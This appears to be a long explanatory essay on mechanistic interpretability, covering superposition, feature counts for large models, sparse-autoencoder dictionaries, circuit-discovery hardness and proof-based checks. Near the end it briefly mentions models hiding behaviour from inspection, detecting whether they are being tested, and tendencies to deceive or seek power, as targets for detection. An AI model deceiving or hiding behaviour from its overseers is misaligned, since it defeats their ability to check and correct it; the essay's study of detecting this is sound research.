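When A and B are both active, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average activation. When B is inactive, its weights don't affect the neurons, so the two groups have the same activation on average. Dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by 0.47 gives a readout that averages 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

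The remaining error is random noise that shrinks like 1/√d. By a rough calculation, about 7,500 random neurons would make all 500 billion ANDs of a million features readable with a cutoff at 1/2, if at most two features are active at a time. This is not much more than the 5,000 neurons that were enough for random subsets. With k features active, the noise grows roughly in proportion to k, so the required width d grows like k².

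These ANDs pass the earlier test for computed features even though the layer is untrained. A list of a trained model's computations that includes everything readable could therefore consist mostly of functions that any random layer of the same shape would provide.

### Arbitrary XORs in language models

There are signs that this happens in practice. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Marks that probes can read XORs of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. The XOR of two unrelated properties, such as whether a statement is true and whether it mentions an animal, is rarely useful, so it would be surprising if training had specifically taught a model to compute such XORs. The random-layer theorem offers a simpler explanation, because a layer that makes two features and their AND readable also makes their XOR readable. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't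 show that it is correct for those models.

Marks worried that readable XORs would make probes unreliable. Suppose we train a probe to detect x₁ using only inputs where x₂ = 0. On those inputs, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ are equal, so the probe might learn either. If it learns the XOR, it will be wrong on every input where x₂ = 1.

Newgas suggests that probes often generalise anyway because researchers usually train them with a penalty on large weights, which favours x₁ over the XOR. In his four-group example, reading x₁ takes total weights of about 4, 4, 2.7 and 2.7 on the groups, while reading the XOR takes 6.7 on each of two groups and 13.3 on a third. The XOR is still readable, but the penalty makes it less likely to mislead a probe.

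The same reasoning limits what we can learn from a successful probe. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a concept may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control. If the probe does equally well there, we can't learn from its success what training added. If it does worse, training has made the concept easier to read, but later layers may still not use it.

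### Testing whether a feature is used

Only an intervention can show that a model uses a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intervened by taking the activations that one feature produced on its own set of neurons and placing them on another feature's set of the same size. In every such pair, the second feature's output was then the largest. This shows that the output layer identifies a feature by which neurons are active, and that their exact values matter much less.

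Another approach is to remove parts of the weights. Braun and colleagues split their network's weights into components, each intended to handle one feature, and switched off half of them at a time. The output changed only slightly if they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply if they switched those off too. Most components therefore mattered mainly for their own features, though some also handled part of a second feature.

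Bhagat and colleagues later traced this kind of network's advantage to the mixing term. The removal test showed that particular weights were necessary for particular outputs, but an intervention can show that a part is used even when researchers are wrong about what it computes. Showing that the network was computing 100 separate ReLUs also required a comparison with a clean target.

It also matters whether researchers carry out the intervention or only estimate its effect. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change, and they take much less computation than removing each part in turn. But *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) notes that attributions based on gradients often approximate a part's causal importance poorly.

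ANDs need a more specific test, because changing either input changes the AND too. We would have to shift the activations so that the readout for A AND B changes while the readouts for A and B stay the same, then check whether the model behaves as if the AND had changed. We would use a random shift of the same size as a control. In a layer like Newgas's, where each AND is spread over all the neurons, the targeted shift would also slightly disturb many other ANDs, so we would need several such tests with different inputs to attribute the effect to the right AND.

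### Evidence from language models

Some findings from language models fit the theory. Hänni and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found that models represent some pairs of consecutive words on small sets of neurons but not on any single neuron. Detecting a pair of consecutive words is an AND of two features, so this is roughly what shared channels would look like. The finding doesn't establish whether the layer computes more such pairs than it has neurons.

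In a 2026 study separate from the one on fourth-power loss, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for error correction in large language models by making small changes to activations. Borobia and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the models correct errors in specific features. This goes further than the general insensitivity to noise that researchers had found in GPT-2. Correcting specific features would also be some evidence that the models use them, since a random layer has no mechanism for restoring particular features.

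Researchers can also look for used computations by removing parts of a model's weights. This is more direct than probing because it tests which weights the model's output depends on. According to Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, earlier methods of this kind could find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. Goodfire's own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, extends the approach to full language models.

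To show computation in superposition in a language model, researchers would need to find a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons, and confirm by intervention that later layers use the outputs of those functions. Training produced such layers in the small networks, but the solutions changed with the loss, the task and the number of active features. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability assigned to the correct next token, and none of the compressed-computation experiments used it. We therefore can't predict from these experiments which kind of code, if any, a language model will learn.

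## What numbers do the bounds give for a real model?

We can put a real model's dimensions into the counting bound and solve for the number of features, but each step needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't supply. For a dense model with 128 billion parameters, reasonable assumptions give between ten million and a few hundred million features per layer, and billions in total. These are order-of-magnitude estimates of how many features the architecture could be set to compute if they were an arbitrary selection of ANDs, and a trained model may compute far fewer.

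### The model

Mistral Medium 3.5, a 2026 model with published weights, is a convenient example because it is dense, meaning it uses every weight for every token. Its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, lists 128 billion parameters. NVIDIA's documentation page, *Mistral Medium 3.5*, lists 88 layers and a width d of 12,288. Each MLP has an inner width of 28,672 and is gated, with three weight matrices instead of two.

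| Part | Weights per layer | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (3 × 12,288 × 28,672) | 1.06 billion | 93 billion |
| Attention | 0.33 billion | 29 billion |
| Token embeddings, input and output | – | 3 billion |

That makes 125 billion. Most of the other 3 billion are presumably in the part of the model that processes images.

### From weights to features

The quickest estimate uses only the layer's width, d. Adler and Shavit's limit is O(d²/log d) features per layer. If we set the hidden constant to one and use a base-2 logarithm, a width of 12,288 gives about 11 million features.

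This ignores the MLP's extra weights, so it's better to count bits. Producing m′ ANDs in any requested order takes about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44) bits. If only the MLP computes features and each of its weights holds 2 bits, the layer has 2.11 billion bits. That limits m′ to about 85 million, at about 24.9 bits per AND. If all 88 layers compute separate lists, the limit for the whole model is 7.5 billion ANDs.

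### How many bits does a weight hold?

According to NVIDIA, the published model stores its weights in an 8-bit format, so each weight can hold at most 8 bits of information. Trained networks seem to use much less than their format allows. Researchers measure how much a model uses by training it on data with no patterns, which it can only memorise, and adding data until it can't memorise any more.

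In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens. The information in such a dataset is known exactly, and the probabilities a trained model assigns to the tokens show how many bits it has stored. Storage in small GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

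Measurements on facts give lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report that Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter on invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two main results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The figure also depends heavily on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only 0.78 bits.

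Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts for up to 40,000 passes through the data. Their main result is that the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width. This is compatible with estimates based on parameters, because each entity had its own token, so the embedding table grew along with the number of facts. In the largest experiment, a model of width 19 memorised 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. That is 2.2 bits per parameter if we include the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters, and 150 bits per parameter if we count only the 4,617 outside it. For datasets of 1,560 facts or more, the figure for all parameters stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 bits.

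I take 2 bits as the central value, with two reservations. First, the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues list has 6.9 million parameters, about 18,000 times fewer than Mistral Medium 3.5. Second, all these experiments measured memorised data. Nobody has measured how many bits of a weight go into computing features, and a model that uses part of its capacity to store facts may have less left for anything else.

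### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the central estimate and changes one thing in each row.

| Assumption | Features per layer | All 88 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP weights only, 2 bits each | 85 million | 7.5 billion |
| 0.78 bits per weight | 35 million | 3.1 billion |
| 3.6 bits per weight | 150 million | 13 billion |
| 8 bits per weight | 320 million | 28 billion |
| Attention weights included | 110 million | 9.6 billion |
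| Outputs in any order, inputs chosen freely | 79 million | 7.0 billion |

The last row uses the unordered bound and assumes that a layer receives as many features as it computes. With tens of millions of inputs to pair up, the estimate hardly changes.

The limit would be much higher if the layer computed the ANDs of half of all possible pairs of input features. Each AND would then take about 2 bits to specify, so the same weights would allow about a billion ANDs from 65,000 input features. Successive layers couldn't all do this, because the next layer would start from a billion features, and half of their pairs would be far more than its weights could specify.

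Features that persist from layer to layer lower the total. A feature from layer 20 may still be in the vector at layer 40, and later layers may strengthen or recompute it. If each feature is on ten layers' lists on average, the 7.5 billion entries represent 750 million distinct features. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined dictionaries of features from different layers in *Gemma Scope 2*, many entries stood for more or less the same concept, and they had to screen out the duplicates. This is some evidence of repetition, but they don't give a rate that we could use here.

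### Mixture-of-experts and looped models

Most of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that are always on, so it passes through only 104 billion parameters.

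Spreading the parameters evenly over the layers and allowing 2 bits for each gives these limits:

| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Features per layer | All 93 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 2.0 billion | 190 billion |
| Parameters that one token uses | 90 million | 8.3 billion |

So an explanation of how the model handles one token would have to cover about as many features as in Mistral Medium 3.5. But a complete account would have to cover all the experts, making it more than twenty times longer.

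Some models released in November 2026 also run the same layers more than once. Raschka describes GLM-5.4, which applies 28 of its 78 layers twice, for 106 layer applications per token. The second pass uses the same weights, so it doesn't increase the bit budget, but any particular answer takes more work to explain because the repeated layers receive different inputs the second time.

### Two reasons to expect fewer

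Nobody knows how to build a layer that reaches the ceiling. With constants set to one and a width of 12,288, Adler and Shavit's construction gives about 430,000 ANDs, and the d^1.5 result from Hänni and colleagues gives 1.4 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. The central estimate of 85 million is 60 to 200 times these figures. Training may find better solutions than theorists have, but no one has shown so far that it does.

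The features also have to fit into the vector between layers. Li and colleagues' formula for random directions implies that a vector of width 12,288 can hold 85 million boolean features, each readable by a weighted sum and a cutoff, only if no more than about 145 are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement on a large model, found an average of just under 300 active features per token in the worst case, using dictionaries that still left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, whose width Anthropic hasn't published, and learned features aren't boolean. Still, if Mistral Medium 3.5 had 300 active features per token, random directions at its width couldn't make even a few thousand features readable without errors. The model would have to tolerate errors, use better codes or have fewer features,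 and the limit on storage would matter more than the limit on computation.

### What researchers have extracted

Sparse autoencoders provide the closest thing to a list of a model's features, but the features they list may not be the ones the model uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the vectors halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They called an entry dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which had about 12 million live entries. Adler and Shavit recount that the researchers thought they were probably still "orders of magnitude short". Adler and Shavit suppose that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features. Both claims are guesses rather than measurements, though they are compatible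 with the estimate for Mistral Medium 3.5.

Later public releases cover more layers and models, with smaller dictionaries:

- *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million entries altogether, many of which probably overlap.
- *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall and colleagues, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most layers have dictionaries of up to 256,000 entries, and four layers in each model have one with a million. It also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. These imitate the computation of all the MLPs together, and have up to 512,000 entries.
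- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 GPUs to train autoencoders for three small Qwen3 models. The dictionaries for the 1.7-billion-parameter model have 16,000 or 65,000 entries each.

The largest version of Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters. If we spread them evenly over its 62 layers, at 2 bits per parameter, the limit is about 37 million features per layer. The biggest dictionary for a layer of that model has about 1/35 as many features. The model may compute far fewer features than the limit allows, so we can't conclude that the dictionary is missing 97% of the model's features.

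### What a full-size dictionary would cost

The first Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That was about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the suite covers, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For the second suite, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data (Google DeepMind, 2025).

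A dictionary with 7.5 billion entries would be 250 times larger than the first Gemma Scope. If training compute grew only with the number of entries, the dictionary would need about 50 times as much as GPT-3 did, which a large laboratory could afford today. But bigger dictionaries also need longer training. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of training steps rose with the compute budget, though somewhat more slowly than the best number of entries. The average Gemma Scope dictionary has about 75,000 entries, and one for a layer of Mistral Medium 3.5 would have 85 million, or 1,100 times as many. If training also had to be 1,100 times longer, the total would be about 57,000 times GPT-3's training compute. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, and wider vectors would increase it.

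The dictionary would also be much larger than the model. Each entry needs one list of 12,288 weights to detect the feature and another to write it back, so a single layer's dictionary would have 2.1 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as all of Mistral Medium 3.5. Dictionaries for all 88 layers would have 184 trillion. A more compact format might exist, since the estimate assumed that the model itself uses only about 25 bits for each feature.

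### Labelling the list

A person or a language model would then have to label each entry with its meaning. The table gives the time this would take one person writing a label every second without stopping, and the cost of using a language model instead.

| List | Entries | One label per second | Machine labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live entries for Claude 3 Sonnet | 12 million | 4.5 months | $60,000 |
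| One layer of Mistral Medium 3.5 | 85 million | 2.7 years | $420,000 |
| All its layers | 7.5 billion | 240 years | $37 million |
| All layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 190 billion | 6,000 years | $950 million |

With eight-hour days and 250 working days a year, the times are more than four times as long. At one second per entry, a thousand people could then label all of Mistral Medium 3.5 in about a year. Each entry would take longer than a second, because a person has to read several passages of text before deciding what they have in common.

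For the machine costs, I assumed 5,000 tokens per entry and a price of $1 per million tokens. I also assumed the procedure McDougall and colleagues use to score their dictionaries. A language model reads passages where the entry is active and passages where it isn't, then writes an explanation. It then gets the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and has to pick out the ones where the entry is active. A cheaper model or shorter passages could easily cut the cost by a factor of ten, and checking the labels more thoroughly could raise it by as much.

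Finding the passages may be harder than labelling them. With 300 of 85 million entries active on each token, the average entry is active once in about 280,000 tokens, so finding twenty examples takes under 6 million tokens of text. But an entry that is active once in ten billion tokens would need 200 billion, and would almost certainly count as dead in a sample of 10 million. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get their own entry, so the features still missing from today's dictionaries are likely to be mostly rare ones. They may be easier to describe once found, because entries that were active less often tended to get slightly better explanations in tests by McDougall and colleagues.

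## Could a full list of computations be found and checked?

The figures for Mistral Medium 3.5 concern the length of a list, but even a short list can be very hard to find. Suppose ten neurons in one of the model's MLPs produce some behaviour together. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose ten neurons out of 28,672, so nobody could try them all. Complexity theory can sometimes show whether a much faster search is possible. To be useful, a list must also be one that a second search would reproduce and that researchers can check against the model.

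### Searching for small circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study such searches in MLPs. A circuit in their sense is a subset of a network's neurons, with the connections between them. They define a series of queries about circuits, including these:

- Sufficient circuit: find at most u neurons that give the same output as the whole network when we delete all the others.
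- Circuit ablation: find at most u neurons whose deletion changes the output.
- Necessary circuit: find at most u neurons that include at least one member of every sufficient circuit.

Each query has a version for one given input and a version for all possible inputs.

| Query | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard |
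| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to a given concept | Polynomial time | Open |

For one input, we can quickly check whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by deleting every other neuron and running what remains. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds such circuits in every network. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is probably harder still, because even checking one may require comparing it with the whole network on every possible input. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations. Adolfi and colleagues use this gap to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches a network on the test data but fails elsewhere.

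Adolfi and colleagues show that the sufficient-circuit query is W[1]-hard, which is evidence that no algorithm can solve it in time that is exponential only in the size of the circuit. Such an algorithm might take 2^u × N² steps to find a circuit of u neurons in a network of N. Finding ten neurons among 1,000 would then take about a billion steps, whereas trying every set of ten means checking 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The hardness result holds even if the exponential part may also depend on the network's depth, its largest weight and its number of inputs and outputs.

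Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and some percentage margins are also too small for any polynomial-time algorithm to guarantee. These limits alone don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

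The quasi-minimal query in the table has a weaker requirement. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose deletion breaks it, but any number of its other neurons may be superfluous. To find such a circuit, we can choose any order in which to delete the neurons. If the output is right before any deletions and wrong after all of them, some single deletion must turn it from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a deletion in about 15 tests for 28,672 neurons. The circuit left just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, though it could contain almost the whole network.

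Adolfi and colleagues think common search methods do something similar. One well-known method removes one component at a time, as long as the behaviour barely changes. Suppose three neurons add 1, 2 and −2 to an output, for a total of 1. Removing any one of them changes the total, so the method keeps all three. But removing the second and third together leaves the total at 1, so the first neuron alone is enough.

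### Fitting the best dictionary

Circuit queries treat neurons as the units, but features in superposition have their own directions, which researchers first have to learn. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary that represents a set of data as sparsely as possible is NP-hard. Even getting within large factors of the best sparsity is hard.

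According to *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015), finding the dictionary with the smallest error is NP-hard even when the dictionary has only two directions and each data point may use just one of them. The task is then to divide the points into two groups and fit a line through the origin to each group. Fitting the lines is easy once we know the groups, but there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 points.

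Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by finding a good fit instead of the best one. Their training loss has many local optima, so the dictionary they learn can depend on the initial weights.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

These theorems show that no fast method works on every network or every dataset. The hard cases in such proofs are typically artificial, with another hard problem encoded in the weights or the data, and training may never produce anything like them. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete circuit queries into logic problems for SAT solvers, which often work well in practice despite the same worst-case hardness. A complete account needs circuits that are small enough to use, but they don't have to be the smallest possible.

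Still, we can't assume that the search is easy in trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks could have structure that makes it easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, or circuits that don't reproduce it faithfully. The theorems cover MLPs and apply to transformers only where researchers search for circuits among MLP neurons.

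Worst-case results matter more if someone has designed the network to hide something. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

### Is there only one list to find?

Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity reproduces a model's activations exactly. Other guarantees also need strong assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe a guarantee for one type of sparse autoencoder that holds if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Another method recovers the directions inside certain functions, but only if researchers can choose the inputs and observe the outputs.

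Even a mild departure from these conditions makes the directions ambiguous. Suppose a "potato" feature is active only when a "food" feature is. If an input contains 3 units of food and 1 of potato, its vector is

3f + p = 4f + (p − f)

where f and p are the two directions. A dictionary with the directions f and p − f therefore works just as well as one with f and p. Peng and colleagues point out that both dictionaries have the same features active on every input, so the two lists agree on what is present even though they disagree about directions.

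Real dictionaries are probably also much smaller than the full set of features. Peng and colleagues prove that a small dictionary with a near-optimal fit still recovers the most common features, if the data are varied enough. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary with a million entries is guaranteed to recover only about the 1,000 most common features, ignoring constant factors. Dictionaries in their simulations recovered a much larger share. When they trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in another.

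Changing only the random starting point also changes the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Shi and colleagues report an earlier comparison of two much smaller dictionaries.

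| Model | Entries per dictionary | Share of entries with a match in another run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 3,072 | 94% | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

All the studies required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose applied this threshold to the directions that detect a feature as well as those that write it back, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, agreement between runs also fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionaries for a single model and changed nothing else.

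Training more dictionaries doesn't quickly complete the list. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of each dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine had roughly 100,000 unmatched entries, three times as many as a single dictionary contains. Many of these had clear explanations, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most entries for GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable entries affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. But the effect was averaged over ordinary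 text, so a rare entry could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

Together, the unstable entries covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. This can happen because many sets of directions span the same space. In three dimensions, for instance, the direction (1, 1, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three axes, so it would count as unmatched even though it is a combination of them. For these features, researchers may be able to agree on the space without agreeing on a list of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the dictionaries and built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

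This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that about 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 persist in all larger ones. Small dictionaries mostly contain common features, which training finds reliably. A list of billions would consist mainly of rare features, where agreement between runs seems weakest.

### Features that split

As dictionaries grow, one entry may be replaced by several narrower ones. The training objective can favour this splitting even when there are no finer features to find, so the new entries don't necessarily correspond to features the model has. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data from just two clusters. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries scored better on the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two entries.

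The same penalty can leave gaps in a feature. Suppose one entry detects words that start with "s" and another detects the word "short". If both are active on "short" with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If the dictionary adds the "starts with s" direction to the entry for "short" and switches the general entry off for that word, the reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to 1. Researchers call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues report an example with these same features in a dictionary for Gemma 2. The general entry looks correct on the words where it is active, so its label does not include the exceptions.

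Allowing more active entries per input may help prevent splitting. Peng and colleagues saw some broad features disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in the largest. This stopped when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest. However, Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active entries reduced agreement between training runs, so a setting that prevents splitting may make the list less reproducible.

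The size of the list also depends on what we treat as a unit. Shi and colleagues describe a second dictionary that researchers trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to approximate each direction, which explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many entries in the original list may therefore be combinations of a much smaller set.

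### What dictionaries leave out

A dictionary's entries never add up exactly to the model's activations, and making dictionaries larger helps less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a formula from 2025 for the unexplained share:

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 entries, 22% for a million and 19% for 85 million, the central estimate for a layer of Mistral Medium 3.5. The constant of 0.186 comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the sizes anyone tested, so it doesn't prove that every dictionary must leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained.

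Other measures of what is missing give different numbers. Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with ten million entries to trace how information flows through an 18-layer model. Shi and colleagues report that 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, still passed through unexplained errors. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

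We can't infer how much of a model's behaviour a dictionary leaves unexplained from how much variance it leaves unexplained. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, the smaller containing only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped the smaller part for the matching part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines an answer.

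### Proofs as a check on explanations

The usual check on a dictionary, which measures how well each entry's label predicts when that entry is active, is a weak test. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with some directions held at or near their random starting values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a much stricter check, which is to use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Running the program makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

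Researchers trained 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all of them used the same mechanism. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on one that is smaller by 1, so nearly all its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output.

Without any explanation, a proof has to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A first shortcut uses the structure of the attention layer. If the model answers correctly whenever the input has at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it also answers correctly on mixtures of those inputs. For example, checking inputs made of 30, 12 and 5 and inputs made of 30, 12 and 9 is enough to cover the input (5, 9, 30, 12).

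A second shortcut uses the finding that larger numbers get more attention, so the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found the same general trade-off. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that came closer to meeting this assumption. These proofs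 therefore test an explanation's accuracy as well as its simplicity.

The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. An explanation leaves out many small terms, and a proof must cover the worst way they could combine. For example, 100 independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1. The gap widens if the next step multiplies these errors by others. Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, with only a small error in each. When the matrices were multiplied together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

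Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for layers in superposition, where interference affects every readout. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but those estimates would no longer be proofs. Their models had no MLPs, so we can't tell from these experiments how long a proof about a layer of shared ANDs would have to be.

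### How short could a complete account be?

An account can be much shorter than a model's weights only if the weights have some regularity. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a one-line description, but there are so few short descriptions that only a tiny share of million-bit strings can have one. At 2 bits per weight, the 128 billion weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 take up 256 billion bits. Fewer than one in 2^2,500,000,000 of the possible settings of those bits have a description that is at least 1% shorter.

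A complete account only has to give the model's behaviour, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. For instance, we can reorder the neurons in an MLP without changing what it computes. But for an MLP with 28,672 neurons, leaving out the order saves only about 380,000 bits, or 34 million over all 88 layers, which is about 0.01% of the total.

A list of features need not be shorter than the weights. The central estimate of 85 million ANDs per layer came from dividing the layer's bits by about 25 bits per AND, so the full list takes up as many bits as the MLP's weights. Labels in words would make it longer. At 60 characters (480 bits) each, 7.5 billion labels would fill about 450 gigabytes, compared with 128 gigabytes for the published model in its 8-bit format.

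Researchers could shorten the account by finding general rules, restricting it to certain inputs or tolerating some errors. Where a model has learned general rules, its weights must have some regularity, but nobody knows how much. General rules can't shorten the account of memorised facts that follow no rule. If a model has memorised the birth dates of a million unrelated people, a complete account must include every date, at about 15 bits each, even if researchers fully understand how the model looks them up.

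## Is a complete account of a frontier model still a reasonable goal?

A laboratory could store a few billion entries and pay for a language model to label them, so the estimated size of a frontier model's feature list doesn't make a complete account hopeless. Finding the right entries is harder, and showing that nothing important is missing is harder still. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped treating the full explanation of a model as their main aim, mostly for practical reasons.

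People who disagree about completeness often have different goals in mind, and the limits affect each one differently:

| Goal | Example | What the limits imply |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list | Every feature each layer computes, with a label | Possibly billions of entries, taking up about as many bits as the weights |
| A complete account of one behaviour | How a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers | May be short; the counting limits set no minimum length |
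| A guarantee of absence | No part of the model works out whether someone is testing it | A single missed feature can make the guarantee false |

### Checking every feature

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who started one of the first systematic programmes in mechanistic interpretability, hoped to use complete lists of a model's features to get guarantees about the model. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, argues that researchers who could list every feature could make claims about all of them. That would be a step towards showing that the model has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception.

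In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He describes a less demanding use for it, a "brain scan" of a new model that should have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He expected such scans within five to ten years and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

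Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. The 30 million figure seems to include every entry in the largest dictionary, although only about 12 million of those were active in the test sample. The billion figure is roughly compatible with the counting limit. At 25 bits per feature and 2 bits per weight, a billion arbitrary features would take the full capacity of a 12.5-billion-parameter model.

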